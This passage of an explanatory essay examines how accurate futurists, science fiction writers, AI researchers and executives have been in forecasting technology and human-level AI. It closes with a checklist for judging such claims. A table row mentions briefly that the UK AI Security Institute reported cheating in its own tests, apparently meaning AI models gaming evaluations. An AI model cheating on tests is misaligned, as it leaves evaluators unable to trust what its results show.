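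So knowing a subject or practising forecasting seems to help, at least over three years. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the recent trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though still no better than the trend rule. Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was about 10,000.

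The tournament had no group of futurists, so it can't show how Kurzweil would have done. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had no clear relation to their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so a good three-year record is weak evidence of who is right about the long run.

### Scoring the futurists

The software engineer Dan Luu graded futurists' predictions that were old enough to check. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people already known to be wrong. Patrick Dixon got 10% of his predictions right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Predictions by others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to grade. For contrast, Luu added people remembered for good predictions. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets.

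Luu found that the poor predictors applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew most of those subjects superficially and rarely studied their own errors. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year every year. In the United States it was rising by about 0.2 years. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Yegge, by contrast, knew his subject well and graded his own predictions more harshly than Luu graded them.

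The percentages are less useful than this diagnosis. Luu graded the predictions alone and strictly, and picked the successful predictors from memory, which may have favoured lucky ones. The predictions also weren't equally hard. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead in his own industry, while Caplan usually bets against someone making a rash claim, a method that wins bets but would never have predicted the internet.

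In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky judged a different group more favourably: the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score their predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and Karnofsky used the predictions about events at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ignoring ambiguous cases | Right, out of all | Right among difficult predictions, ignoring ambiguous cases |
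|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Arb's difficulty ratings help explain these scores. Nearly all of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel. Asimov did as well on difficult predictions as on the rest. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones.

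Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. Luu objects that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen. Karnofsky also had a reason to want a good result. At the time, he co-led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, which is hard to believe if long-range forecasts are worthless. But he published the full data, and Arb offered critics $5 for each entry they persuaded it to change. Karnofsky's verdict of "fine" is reasonable for Asimov and Clarke.

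Luu also accuses Karnofsky of misreading Armstrong's assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Luu is right that the 12% marked "true" was a share of all the volunteers' judgements, not of the predictions. If one averages the judgements on each prediction, only 3 of the 105 come out as "true". But averaging moves scores towards the middle, so it also reduces the share rated "false", from 52% of individual judgements to 30% of predictions. The averages therefore don't show that Kurzweil did worse than Karnofsky thought.

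The fullest test of professional futurism examined *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn co-founded. The book lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

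Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely these innovations seemed, so 45% could be a good or a bad score. The confidence is easier to judge. Kahn and Wiener gave a second list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to 5 to 1, or 83%, so they must have put the main list higher still. If they had given every item on it exactly 83%, their average Brier score would have been

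0.45 × (0.83 − 1)² + 0.55 × 0.83² ≈ 0.39

which is much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

Kahn and Wiener's score of 45% is close to those of Asimov and Clarke, and to the 42% that one group of volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. This may be a coincidence, since the predictions weren't equally difficult. But Kurzweil, like Kahn and Wiener, was far more confident than his results justified. Overconfidence is a more serious fault when readers plan around the predictions.

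### Experts and non-experts on AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to compare experts with other people directly. They labelled 62 of 95 dated predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the others. They suggested, plausibly, that expertise might not help because experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, which isn't available for predictions about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

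But this was the comparison with the spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the column they used recorded how someone had reached a prediction, and in particular whether it relied on expert authority. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again:

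| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, and futurists' predictions are closer to those of researchers trying to build human-level AI than to those of the wider field. However, the data is limited. The cleaned version, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, includes only six futurists who made predictions after 2000.

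The database also contains mostly public statements, which tend to give dates very roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. People with exciting views are more likely to announce them. In a 1973 survey described in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents thought human-level AI would take at least 50 years, despite early AI research's reputation for bold promises.

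### How definitions change the date

Forecasts of human-level AI also differ because "human-level" has no fixed meaning. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers about it both in terms of tasks and in terms of occupations. Epoch AI describes another survey, in which 421 volunteers made forecasts for 2025 and beyond. The table also includes the main forecasts from earlier sections and a firmer version of Amodei's forecast, quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

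| Who, and when | Date | What has to exist | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | 2029 | AI that can do everything any human can | Trends in computing and brain scanning |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 (50% chance) | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Survey |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 (50% chance) | Unaided machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Same survey |
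| Musk, 2024 | 2025 | AI smarter than any single human | No published method |
| Amodei, January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | No published method |
| 421 volunteers, for 2025 | 2030 (median) | Same wording as the researchers' 2047 forecast | Survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050 (median, if it comes before 2100) | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Survey with written reasons |
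| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, if nobody slows AI down | AI that beats the best experts at virtually all mental tasks | Published model and METR's Anthropic study |
| Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | Recent progress, especially in mathematics |

The two 2023 dates are 69 years apart, although the second milestone should come no later than the first, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job made up of those tasks. Almost the whole gap must therefore come from the wording. In a 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers also put the full automation of labour much later than machines that could do every task, at 122 years away.

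The 2025 volunteers gave a date 17 years earlier than the researchers did for the same definition. That gap is about a quarter of the one caused by wording in these two surveys, and it comes from who answered and when. Most of the volunteers found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and three quarters thought AI of this kind had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

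Even the organisers describe their milestones inconsistently. Epoch AI thought the 2025 survey's definition seemed to include robotics, while AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as covering only cognitive tasks. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote sets it at "top human performance", which is much higher.

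The format in which people answer can also affect their estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a survey in which people gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

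### Which claims outsiders can check

| Case | Published method | Data others can re-analyse | Stated uncertainty | Correction of errors | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon chart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Yes, with redactions | Very little | Yes | Too early to tell | Internal data, but no tests of its own |
| UK AI Security Institute | In outline | Little | Sometimes | Reported cheating in its own tests | Yes, if companies agree |
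| AI Futures Project | Yes, with code | Yes | Yes | Yes, and paid its critics | No |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes, for computing | Rarely | Defended most of his misses | Not part of his method |
| Musk | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, at his own company |

Preparedness work does better on most of these tests, but no case in the table passes all of them. Access and openness tend to conflict. Executives have the best access and usually publish the least reasoning. A critic could examine the AI Futures Project's model in detail because it contained no company secrets, but nobody can do the same with METR's redacted study.

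Openness also exposed the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Sotala (2016) pointed out that Grace could spot it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

But a published method can still be unsound. Luu's example is Bio Anchors, a long report that Ajeya Cotra wrote before she joined METR. It estimated about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. According to Luu, that estimate could fall to 34% if computing stopped getting cheaper after 2025, and could rise no higher than 88% even if computing became free. Most of the result therefore depended on a guess about computer hardware by someone who wasn't a hardware expert. Luu concludes that this is basically what Kurzweil did, with probabilities added.

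Karnofsky anticipates this objection, arguing that forecasters of this kind, unlike the science fiction writers, spent thousands of hours weighing arguments and trained themselves in calibration. Despite that effort, their estimates about hardware are still guesses. But Cotra's report let readers see which guess mattered and substitute their own, which they couldn't do when Musk gave only a date.

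Preparedness groups also share data and assumptions, as the AI Futures Project's November forecasts did, so their agreement is less informative. Surveys such as the one for 2025 attract people who already follow this work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts.

Some popular forecasts pass tests that professional ones fail. Armstrong and Sotala used Kurzweil's claim that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as an example of a prediction that could be checked without rewording. An executive with a stake in the outcome can also be right. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, and would do so within a year or a year and a half. It later emerged that he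 meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how the institute then asked its panel how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of these problems. Experts gave it a 60% chance by 2040. Panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored him or dismissed his claim as company talk. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced that AI had solved Navier–Stokes, building on a strategy by two mathematicians in Madrid. Hassabis had named the wrong company, but his date was off by only about two months.

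### Measuring the present and predicting the future

The two groups differ most in how much they measure. METR and the government institutes test models themselves, while most popular commentary relies on other people's test results or on none. A government that wants to know whether a model can attack a company's network today can learn more from a few test runs than from a futurist, however skilled at forecasting.

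Tests can quickly stop being useful, though. Stanford HAI (2026), an AI research institute at Stanford University, reports that this now happens within months to some tests meant to last for years. A test result also doesn't settle what will happen next. In a pilot study, METR (2025) gave eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters imaginary test results and asked what would follow. For example, it asked how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI had matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. People can accept the same test result and still give very different answers to that question.

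The survey for 2025 shows how forecasts get worse as they move away from what people measure well:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench (computer-security tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Will OpenAI raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high"? | 30% chance | Yes |
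| Share of Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The volunteers' forecasts were very accurate on two of the tests but much less accurate on the risk rating and public opinion. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so even accurate forecasts for one year can't show which group is right about the date.

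Professionals aren't always good at predicting test scores either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's questions soon after the survey closed.

### Checks for any claim about advanced AI

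- Look for a definition, a date and a probability. Without all three, nobody can score the claim properly.
- Separate what someone measured from what they expect. A test score describes one model on one set of tasks, and any step from there to jobs or disasters is a forecast.
- Ask for the person's full record, including the failures, and find out who graded it.
- Change the least certain number in the argument and see how far the conclusion moves.
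- Trace the supporting evidence back to its origin, because several forecasts may rely on the same estimate.
- Find out what outsiders weren't allowed to see, and who decided that.
- If the speaker stands to gain, look for evidence from someone who doesn't.
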